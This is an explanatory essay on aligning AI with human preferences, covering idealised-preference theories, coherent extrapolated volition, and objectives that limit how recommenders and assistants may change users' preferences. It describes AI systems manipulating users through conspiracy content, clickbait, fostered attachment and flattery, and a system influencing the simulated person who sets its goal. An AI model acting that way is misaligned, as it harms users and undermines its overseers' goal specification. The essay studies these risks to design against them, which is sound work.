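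The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who are glad they use it and 1,000 who regret it. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second answer a survey, the company receives 100 favourable answers and 20 unfavourable ones. It would conclude that 83% of its users are glad, when the true figure is 50%. It could correct for this if it knew each group's response rate, but the people who regret using the app may have stopped opening it.

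Personal models avoid averaging across people, but they need considered answers from each person. Someone who works two jobs may never finish the dialogue. Her assistant would then have to rely on her clicks, or on a definition of respect learned from people with more free time.

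## Computing what people would want under better conditions

Someone who never finishes a dialogue about respect might reach a view if she had more time. A system could try to predict that view and act on it. A person's idealised preference is what she would want under specified better conditions, such as full information. Philosophers developed the idea as an account of what is good for someone, and AI researchers later adopted it as a possible goal for machines.

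### Advice from a better-informed self

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without praise or pressure from others. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Suppose a man avoids dogs because one bit him when he was four. His aversion is irrational if thinking about how rarely dogs bite would make it fade; otherwise it passes the test, however odd it seems.

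Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), asked what an informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help, but he doesn't know this. Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who knows all the facts, would want Lonnie to choose clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to carry a guidebook even though he has no use for one himself.

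Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* is about what people would want if they knew more facts about the world, had more time to consider arguments, and understood themselves better. For example, someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes may believe she acts from kindness, but might stop if she could see how much she is driven by bitterness towards the people who wear them.

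A system that served idealised preferences would avoid many mistakes, but it could still help a well-informed person to be cruel. Some philosophers, including Kant and Parfit, reply that reason rules out certain aims. On this view, a man who gives up his health and friendships to count blades of grass is irrational even if he knows every relevant fact. Gabriel thinks this view is not a good basis for AI systems because philosophers agree too little about which aims reason requires.

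### Correcting identified errors

A more modest approach removes the effects of known errors and leaves the person's other preferences unchanged. Suppose that in one month the late-night viewer's app logs 90 videos after 11 p.m., and 25 of them played after she fell asleep. Developers can drop those 25 without any theory of what an ideal viewer would watch.

Economists who correct choices in this way often assume that stable preferences will remain once the errors are gone. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden challenged this assumption in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016). They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on how the two are displayed, and imagine a SuperReasoner with the customer's feelings but unlimited attention, reasoning ability and self-control. The SuperReasoner might still want cake more when it is at the front, without holding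 a false belief or making a logical mistake. Removing the customer's errors therefore may not reveal a preference between cake and fruit that stays the same however they are displayed.

The best reply gives up the idea of an inner chooser but still corrects errors. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. They then rank one option above another only if she never picks the lower one when the higher one is available. If the customer once refused the fruit because a label wrongly said it contained nuts, they discard that choice. If she always takes cake or fruit over a stale sandwich, both rank above the sandwich, but neither ranks above the other because she sometimes picks each when both are available.

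This reply works for mistakes that the person would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. It gives a system no guidance when her remaining choices conflict, which is where the late-night viewer most needs help. Developers could settle her case by treating tiredness as an error and discarding what she chose at midnight, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observation alone can't justify this.

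### Extrapolation as a goal for AI

Three more ambitious proposals would construct a complete goal for an AI system from facts about people.

| Proposal | What goes in | What the system computes | Who chooses the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of everyone's minds | What people would agree on if they were wiser | Programmers at first, then possibly the extrapolated people |
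| Indirect normativity | A model of one brain and a place for it to think | The goal it would choose after long reflection | Whoever specifies the brain, the setting and the time |
| Preference synthesis | One person's partial preferences and meta-preferences | A single weighted reward function | Researchers, guided by the person's meta-preferences |

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, because he wanted the box with the diamond. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent system apply this distinction to all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

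The wish to be a better person can overrule a present desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. A system that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that this belief will probably grow stronger. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

He also describes three reasons to distrust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability in what someone would want. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when a man would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

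The system acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted a lower standard for preventing things than for promoting them. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that probably justifies stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but it may not justify filling people's lives with them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

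Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules before he finished the essay. He came to see the rules about coherence and influence as ones people might choose later, because building them in could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. The programmers would write only an initial procedure, which could rewrite itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes favoured that. He thinks programmers deserve no more votes than anyone else, but he concedes that different initial procedures might lead to different final ones, each justified by its own standards. The programmers' first choice could then decide the outcome, even if extrapolated humanity endorsed every later step.

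In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity, a term he takes from Nick Bostrom, means defining a system's goal by describing a process that would determine it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) explains that under his proposal, developers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The system's goal is the utility function (a rule that assigns values to outcomes) that the simulated person finally produces.

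A definition can be exact even if nobody can work out the answer, as with the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The AI system would have to estimate what the simulated person would conclude, much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes without listing them. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines a world's utility as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. He claimed that his 2012 proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

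Choices about the simulation can be moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people may be less charitable and reason less well, so a designer might leave hunger out of the simulation. But people may care about the hungry partly because they can go hungry themselves. The designer also has to decide whose brain to simulate and how long it should think.

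A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* worried that the AI system might influence the answer. Suppose the simulated person chooses a goal based partly on her predictions of how the system would respond to each option. The system could then have an incentive to influence her, even though she exists only in a definition, by behaving in whatever way would lead her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve.

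### Combining a person's partial preferences

Armstrong's programme starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons someone makes in her own mental model of a situation, such as thinking that she would rather be rested tomorrow than see one more video. Researchers would identify these comparisons, along with her meta-preferences, and combine them into a single reward function. They would also need some guarantee that noise in the data, or a slightly different method of combining the preferences, wouldn't lead to a terrible result.

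The weights can decide the outcome. Suppose the late-night viewer's wish to sleep has a strength of 5 and her wish for another video has a strength of 6. She wants any desire she has while tired to count for half, so the video scores 3 and sleep wins. But suppose she also wants any rule she adopted only to satisfy other people to count for half, and the eleven o'clock rule is one of these. Sleep then falls to 2.5, and the video wins. Researchers have to decide how much weight to give each meta-preference, and what to do if she has another meta-preference for ignoring both.

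Armstrong wants a theory of what human values are because the usual evidence for them, people's statements, choices and regrets, agrees mainly in familiar situations and may conflict in a world that AI has changed. He compares this evidence to a thermometer and a barometer in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. The two instruments would be almost interchangeable there, but they would stop agreeing once it began to rain.

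A reward function built from present wants also has to apply to things that don't exist yet. Someone who values friendship may have to decide whether a chatbot that remembers her birthday counts as a friend. Armstrong later studied this problem as concept extrapolation, the subject of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One example in the interview is an AI system that recognises hot dogs and then sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. The interview also discusses whether there is only one right way to extend a concept. If there are several right ways to extend friendship, even a perfect record of what the person values now would not determine what the system should do.

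### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) and Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) question whether a fully informed self is possible. To choose well between two lives, that self would have to know what living each one is like, and a written description might not be enough.

Some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. Someone who remembers living in a city can't know what that life is like the way the Amish person does. We could imagine someone trying many lives and forgetting each one before the next. But to compare them she would have to get all her memories back, and her reaction to remembering hundreds of lives at once might be a poor guide to any of them.

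Rosati adds that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A cautious woman may be unable to enjoy gambling as a gambler does, and the gambler may be unable to feel the peace she finds in a quiet week. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would need a very different personality from hers, so it is unclear why she should care what that person wants for her.

A defender of Railton can reply that an adviser needn't resemble the person she advises. A doctor can tell a patient what to drink without sharing his tastes. But the doctor's advice is good because it improves the patient's health, which other doctors can check. In a full-information theory, the adviser's wants determine what is good for the person, so there is no independent way to check whether she cares about the wrong things.

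Extrapolating less far would make the adviser more recognisable to the person it advises. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree with. He does not apply this limit to a superintelligent system, partly because he wants it to find present practices that people would later condemn as they now condemn slavery. A system limited to short steps might never find these practices, but long steps might lead it to conclusions that no living person could recognise as her own. Few people want an everyday assistant, such as one for shopping, to look for their moral errors, so short steps seem enough there.

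### When the order of experiences matters

Even if one person could have every relevant experience, the order might affect what she wanted at the end. Suppose a woman is equally fond of company and solitude. We record her preference as a number that starts at 0 and is positive when she prefers company. She will spend one month in a shared house and another alone in a cabin.

The shared house adds 4 if she starts at 0 or above, because she enjoys the company, but only 1 if she already prefers solitude, because the house feels crowded. The cabin subtracts 4 if she starts at 0 or below, but only 1 if she already prefers company, because she is lonely for much of the month.

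| Order | Start | After the first month | After the second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, then cabin | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Cabin, then house | 0 | −4 | −3 |

She has had the same two experiences in both cases and remembers both, but she ends up wanting company in one and solitude in the other. More experience doesn't help, because if she repeats the two months in the same order, her preference becomes 6 in the first case and −6 in the second.

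The order matters here because the first month changes how she responds to the second. If the house always added 4 and the cabin always subtracted 3, she would end at 1 in either order. A system could average the results of the two orders, which gives 0, but then it would treat her as having no preference, when either order would leave her with one. It could use the order she would prefer now, but she might have no view, or she might choose the house first only because it is available in June.

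A defender of idealised preferences can accept some of this. If every order led the person to reject a third option, such as a year of night shifts, the system would have a good reason to avoid it. Extrapolation would then rule out some futures without choosing among the rest, which is less than a complete utility function provides but could still prevent serious mistakes.

### Testing an extrapolation

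Nobody can ask a person's idealised self what she wants. Fred's case is easy to check because someone can open the boxes and see whether he changes his request. For longer extrapolations, researchers could record a system's predictions, have people spend several weeks considering the question, and then compare the predictions with the conclusions people reached. They could also randomly vary the order in which people meet the arguments. Accurate predictions across all the orders would support the extrapolation over those few weeks. If different orders led to different conclusions, there would be no single answer for the system to predict.

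Approval from the idealised self is much weaker evidence, because that self could approve of the process whether it made Nora value only solitude or only company.

Language models can already make predictions about individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer a social survey as each of them. The model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In a harder test in 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people with their "digital twins", models given extensive data about each person. The correlation between the people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less.

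Both projects tested predictions of what people say when asked, which may not be what they would say after reflection. The personal models built from dialogues about respect predicted judgements that people made after reflecting. But those models were given the dialogues, and it is easier to predict how someone will apply a view she has just worked out than to predict what view she will reach by reflecting. When people's judgements change over time, as some did in the kidney study, researchers also have to decide which answers a model should predict.

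No result of this kind validates a claim about what someone would want after centuries of thought or with full information. A model can also be accurate on average and still be wrong about unusual people. Suppose 80 of 100 late-night viewers would decide, after careful thought, to set a limit. A model that predicts a limit for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about the other 20, including any viewer who would decide against a limit because midnight is the only time she has to herself.

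## Limiting how a system may change preferences

Developers who can't predict what the late-night viewer would want after careful thought could still try to stop their app from changing what she wants. They then wouldn't have to decide which of her preferences are authentic. Carroll and colleagues studied three objectives that work this way in their 2024 analysis of changing reward functions. All three rely on the inaction baseline, in which the system does nothing.

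### Three ways to use the baseline

The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system:

max_π E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})].

Each cognitive state θ counts in proportion to its probability at step t under π_noop, the policy of doing nothing. Suppose that without the app, the viewer would have a 70% chance of tiring of cooking videos by spring and a 30% chance of still liking them. A cooking video would be worth −1 to her if she had tired of them and 4 if she still liked them. In spring, a cooking video therefore scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5 even if the app's recommendations have made her love them, so the app gains nothing by strengthening her taste.

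This objective protects Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, because he would have stayed in his natural state if left alone. But if Bob's friends were already drawing him into conspiracy theories, the score would be based on the preferences he was going to acquire from them, so the system would show him more of these theories. The system would also still push Derek to become a poet. He would go on wanting to be one if left alone, so his later unhappiness doesn't affect the score.

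The constrained objective scores each step by the person's current preferences, but allows only policies that leave the development of those preferences unchanged:

max_π E[Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})], subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

The app may please the viewer as much as it can, as long as each way her preferences could develop stays exactly as likely as it would have been without the app. If she had a 50% chance of tiring of cooking videos, a policy that made it 51% would break the rule, however much she enjoyed the videos. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing.

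ParetoUD allows some influence. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, a property that a policy π has if

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] ≥ E_{π_noop}[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] for every reachable θ.

A policy passes if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have, including those that only some other policy would give her. The system then picks a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

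The table applies this to Bob over three steps, using the same payoffs as before.

| Steps on which the system shows conspiracy theories | Total by natural preferences | Total by influenced preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

A policy must score at least 30 by Bob's natural preferences and at least −300 by his influenced ones, and only inaction meets both requirements. Acting at random doesn't help, because even a 1% chance of showing him the theories once lowers the natural total by 1.1 on average. Inaction has the lowest score by Bob's influenced preferences, but it is still allowed because it is the standard of comparison.

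ParetoUD never adds or compares the scores of Bob's different selves, so neither self could gain by exaggerating. It also permits some influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to choose either. Taylor would judge the two careers differently after choosing one, but would always consider staying undecided the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to persuade Taylor to take up either career. It doesn't determine which, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide Taylor's career.

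The rule would be harder for a more capable system to satisfy, because such a system could bring about more cognitive states. If the system could also turn Taylor into someone who would rather stay undecided, the preferences of that possible Taylor would rule out both careers.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared these three objectives with five others. Three of the five score outcomes by the person's current, initial or final preferences. The fourth, a myopic objective, scores only one step ahead. The fifth, a privileged objective, uses a single set of preferences that developers choose in advance, such as those of an idealised self.

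The table shows the best-scoring behaviour in four of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Bob starts in his natural state, the news reader still trusts the site, and Diana, whom an AI trainer could nudge to exercise, starts out tired. Where several policies tie, the table gives the one the researchers considered least desirable.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
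| Current preferences | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudges her |
| Final preferences | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | News | Nudges her |
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned | Leaves her alone |
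| Privileged | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

They find that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid the conspiracy theories, the unhappy poet and the clickbait, but they never get Diana off the couch. A privileged objective could do well in all four cases if developers knew which preferences to privilege, but that is the question they were trying to avoid.

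Each example proves that an objective can fail but doesn't show how often it would. Other objectives might do better than these eight. The examples also assume that developers know exactly what people want and how it would change, so real systems would face more problems. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory that settles such cases.

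### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, introduces the term *delicate state* for any part of the world that is easy to influence for the worse and hard to specify a goal for. A person's preferences seem to fit this description. Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the system's incentive to control a delicate state, rather than specify the right goal for it.

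A video recommendation can earn reward because the viewer already likes that kind of video, or because it changes her tastes so that she watches more later. A path-specific objective counts only the first kind of reward. One way to do this is to calculate the reward as if her tastes had developed naturally, so Carroll and colleagues group this method with the natural-shifts objective.

Under an ordinary engagement objective, the serial that the viewer found dull until she acquired a taste for it is worth 24 extra minutes of viewing over 30 nights. If her tastes had stayed the same, it would have reduced her viewing by 10 minutes every night, so its path-specific score is −300. An app that maximizes the path-specific score therefore no longer has an incentive to cultivate the taste.

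The same calculation also leaves out any harm done by changing her tastes. Suppose a true-crime video is worth 5.1 to her and a nature documentary 5.0, by the tastes she would have had without the app. The app shows her true crime every night, and after a year she is too anxious to enjoy anything else. The calculation neither rewards nor penalizes the app for making her anxious. The natural-shifts objective leads a system to serve clickbait for the same reason, since it keeps scoring by the preferences of a reader who still trusts the site.

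Whether such side effects matter depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A state is stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and face influences that push in many directions. Carroll and colleagues reply that stability is hard to assess, and that a simulated recommender in the same paper does not appear stable.

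Experiments with people give some support to both sides. Liu and colleagues found that slanted video recommendations hardly moved most people's political attitudes, which suggests that these attitudes are stable over a single session. People's wants may be less stable. Kirk and colleagues did not train their chatbots to make people more attached, yet sadness at the end of conversations grew faster among users of the relationship-seeking chatbots. Removing any reward for attachment would probably not have prevented this.

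A path-specific objective also lets a system exploit preferences people already have. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained earned approval mostly by recognising users who already wanted encouragement for a harmful habit. That approval didn't depend on changing the users, so it would still count towards the objective.

### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, so developers should govern the change instead of trying to prevent it. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to increase her well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within five constraints:

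- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, she doesn't reject what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to a baseline that the developers choose.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't become less accurate.
- Inner coherence: the layers of her preferences don't conflict too much.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

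The reflective-endorsement constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, and D measures how strongly she would then prefer a readily available alternative. The designers choose ε, the amount of dissatisfaction they will tolerate. The constraint would rule out the false sales pitch for an 8K television, because the shopper regrets her purchase as soon as it arrives.

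It does not rule out Bob's conversion, because he ends up glad to be a conspiracy theorist, so D is low. Carroll and colleagues describe an earlier version of this dispute. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge might have manipulated her into that judgement, and proposed that she should approve both before and after.

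Using endorsement as a constraint is safer than using it as the objective, because the system gains nothing from approval beyond the required level. But if the policy with the highest estimated well-being would leave the person dissatisfied, the system could make that policy admissible by changing her until she approved. The other four constraints would have to prevent this.

### Whether the other constraints prevent manufactured endorsement

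Nora, who lost interest in her friends over a year with an AI assistant, is a harder case than Bob because she changed slowly and nobody lied to her. Kanwal and Tran measure influence by the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The distance from the baseline may never exceed a maximum, δ, and its sum over time may not exceed a budget, B. Suppose, as before, that Nora's wish to see her friends falls by 5 points a month from 90, and that it would have stayed at 90 without the assistant. If δ is 20, the assistant breaks the limit in the fifth month, when the distance reaches 25. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the total distance from the baseline, so even a gradual change breaks the limit once that distance exceeds δ.

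The assistant could still lower her wish to 70 within that limit. If Nora no longer minds cancelled dinners at 70, that is enough to get her endorsement. A tighter limit would make this harder, but it would equally restrict changes she might welcome. Lasting change also keeps using up the budget. A permanent gap of 10 uses 120 units in a year and 1,200 in ten years, even if it comes from a love of music she is glad to have found.

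The formula compares expected preferences, which are averages, so it can also miss severe effects on a few people. If the assistant moved 2% of users by 60 points and nobody else, the average would move by only 1.2 points.

The epistemic integrity constraint would probably stop the system from converting Bob to conspiracy theories, as long as the theories are false and he comes to want them because he believes them. It gives Nora little protection, because an assistant can replace her friends by being pleasant and always available, without giving her any false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran limit the constraint to factual errors so that a system doesn't treat moral disagreement as a mistake to correct.

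Inner coherence could even favour the change. Suppose Nora values friendship but prefers quiet evenings with the assistant, and we score this conflict at 3 a month, or 36 over a year. If she stops valuing friendship after three months, the total is only 9, so a limit of 20 would permit this change but forbid her continuing to value friendship while the conflict lasts. The assistant could also end the conflict by getting her to see her friends. Kanwal and Tran have this kind of solution in mind, since they want practical goals to serve a person's deeper commitments. But their formula measures only the amount of conflict between the layers, so it doesn't distinguish between the two solutions.

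The empowerment constraint helps most at the start. While the assistant is unsure what Nora wants, it should avoid doing anything that would make her lose the friendships. This protection weakens as the assistant becomes more confident, and it can easily become confident about a contented person with few conflicting wants. Kanwal and Tran also don't give a formula for the constraint, so it is unclear how much it would rule out.

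The constraints would therefore block many lies and sudden conversions, but a slow and truthful change that leaves Nora content could satisfy all five. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. If the period included January, when Nora still missed her friends, her objection that month would count. But this requirement would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired and is glad afterwards.

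Kanwal and Tran present the constraints as one possible set and leave the thresholds, the distance measure and the baseline open. They criticize ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. Their own framework can avoid this only after someone decides how much change to allow and what to compare it with.

### Tutors and therapists

Both decisions are especially difficult for systems whose purpose is to change people. Suppose a student's interest in maths is 30 out of 100 in September. By June it would be 20 with no tutor, 55 with an AI tutor and 60 with a human one. If designers allow a gap of at most 10 from the baseline, the AI tutor is acceptable only if the baseline is the result with a human tutor.

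| Baseline | Interest in June under the baseline | Gap with the AI tutor | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 20 | 35 | No |
| Interest stays as it was in September | 30 | 25 | No |
| Human tutor | 60 | 5 | Yes |

Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. This lets the AI tutor do its job, but it also means the limit can require influence. An AI tutor that left the student's interest at 30 would now be 30 points from the baseline and would break the limit. The choice of human tutor matters too. One may make students love maths, while another gets them through the exam but leaves them disliking the subject for life. To choose between them, designers have to decide how a student's interests ought to develop, and they adopted a limit on influence to avoid such decisions.

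Therapy raises the same problem in a more serious form. Imagine a man who has come to believe he is better off alone and rarely leaves his flat. A therapist might encourage him to meet a friend for coffee, although he doesn't want to go. If the therapy succeeds, he will want company again. The constrained objective forbids this therapy because it changes how his preferences develop. ParetoUD forbids it if his current self would rate it below being left alone. Under the natural-shifts objective, the therapist would have to judge each session by the preferences he would have had without therapy, and might end up helping him feel more comfortable staying at home.

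Leaving a withdrawn person alone isn't neutral, since they may become more withdrawn. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction or violence, and that respecting the person's agency may then require intervention. However, a company could use the same argument to justify almost any change it wanted to make. A developer who believed that most people waste their evenings could describe steering them towards something else as a treatment.

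The man's own request for help could distinguish therapy from such steering. He may dread each outing and still want to become someone who enjoys company. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express this wish directly, because its reward functions rate what the system does but not the change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest extending the model so that people can rate such changes. A system could then help a man who asks to become more sociable and leave alone one who is content with his solitude.

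A person's original request is a weaker guide to which changes in their preferences are acceptable when their aims change during the process. A woman may start therapy to save her marriage and finish it wanting to leave. A therapist who held her to the original request might keep her in a marriage she has good reason to end. But if the therapist accepts whatever she wants by the final session, the therapy itself may have produced her approval of the change.

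## Using values and role standards in place of preferences

Human therapists face the same difficulty, but they can handle it without working out which of a client's wishes are authentic. Under professional standards, a therapist should not push a client towards saving or leaving her marriage, or make her dependent on the therapy, however her wishes change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow similar standards. In their view, a person's preferences are evidence of her values, but satisfying those preferences should not be the system's goal.

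### Four assumptions about preferences

They call the view they reject preferentism and divide it into four theses.

| Thesis | Objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent | People construct preferences from values and reasons, and sometimes can't rank two options | Model how people weigh their values before they choose |
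| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, and maximising utility doesn't make a preference acceptable | Build systems with limited goals that can reason about norms |
| Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences | Her preferences change, vary by context and depend on other people | Use standards suited to the system's task or role |
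| Aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | The total may not reflect people's welfare or what is right | Use standards that the people affected negotiate |

One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to rank these options, which isn't the same as valuing them equally. If each were worth 50 to her, a free flight worth 1 would make moving the better option. But she would probably still find the choice hard even with the free flight, so no pair of numbers describes her view. An assistant that had to assign numbers anyway might steer her towards one country before she had formed a preference.

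Defenders of expected utility theory reply that gaps like this leave people open to exploitation. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Leeds against one in Lyon. She swaps the Leeds job for the Lyon job, then swaps that for the Leeds job with £1,000 less pay. She has no objection to either swap, but she ends up with a worse version of the job she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Thornley and Petersen showing that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down, so she would keep the Lyon job.

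Scoring everything on one scale can also give a system an incentive to influence what users ask for. Suppose developers train an assistant to maximise its total score across all requests, and it scores 9 for praising a poem but 6 for helping with a difficult conversation. It would raise its total by encouraging users to ask for praise, even if it handled every request well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system no preference between kinds of request, so that it tries to do each task well but gains nothing by changing what people ask for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

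Adding up many people's preferences raises a further problem, because the total may not measure what the developers care about. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted stories, but the total would measure only their enjoyment and leave out the writers' claims to their work.

Preferentism is common in the research literature. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most left values undefined and used preferences instead. Their review starts from the critique of preferentism, so its figures show how often researchers make this substitution, not whether it is a mistake. Smart and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly replace human raters with synthetic data and language models acting as judges, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values a model learns.

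### What a role standard requires

Developers already train chatbots on role standards to some extent, although they usually call the data human preferences. They typically ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and a rater can recognise a good letter of apology without wanting to apologise to anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF, as developers use it, teaches a model an approximation of these standards rather than anyone's personal reward function.

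The right standard depends on the system. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four requirements for such an assistant:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her wishes in one context carry over to another.
- When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without trying to make the decision for her.
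- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, so it may try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger, and may refuse to help with direct harm.

An assistant can meet much of this standard without knowing which of a person's wants are authentic. For example, it can give her accurate information about both countries without deciding where she really wants to live. But it still has to know what she values to put those values ahead of a request, and it needs some way to recognise manipulation to let her values change without it.

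### Thick models of value

A system meant to respect someone's values needs a way to represent them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes thick models of value, which are structured descriptions of what people care about and why. The name draws on a philosophical distinction that Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. A thin concept such as "good" evaluates something while barely describing it, and a thick concept such as "honest" or "cruel" both evaluates and describes.

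A preference ranking is thin because it leaves out a person's reasons. If a woman puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or her family has pressured her. A thick model would include her reasons, so a system could treat the two cases differently.

Writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Each response is helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which sense.

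Edelman and colleagues therefore want to restrict what can enter a model as a value. One restriction excludes things that matter only as a means to something else, as money does for most people. Another requires that people live by the value or use it to justify what they do. Developers could also check whether a value remains beneficial from many points of view, as honesty tends to, or whether it improves on another value. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might find that respect for the listener explains when each should come first.

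They compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what a person can express with it. The comparison makes the restrictions seem more neutral than they are. A man who thinks building a family fortune is part of a good life would object to a filter that excluded wealth as merely a means to other things. An interviewer could ask why the fortune matters to him and record his answer, but someone would still have to decide which answers qualify. Edelman and colleagues describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

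### The moral graph

One implementation comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They recruited 500 Americans who were representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a son who wouldn't do his homework, and a third user wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The process then had five steps:

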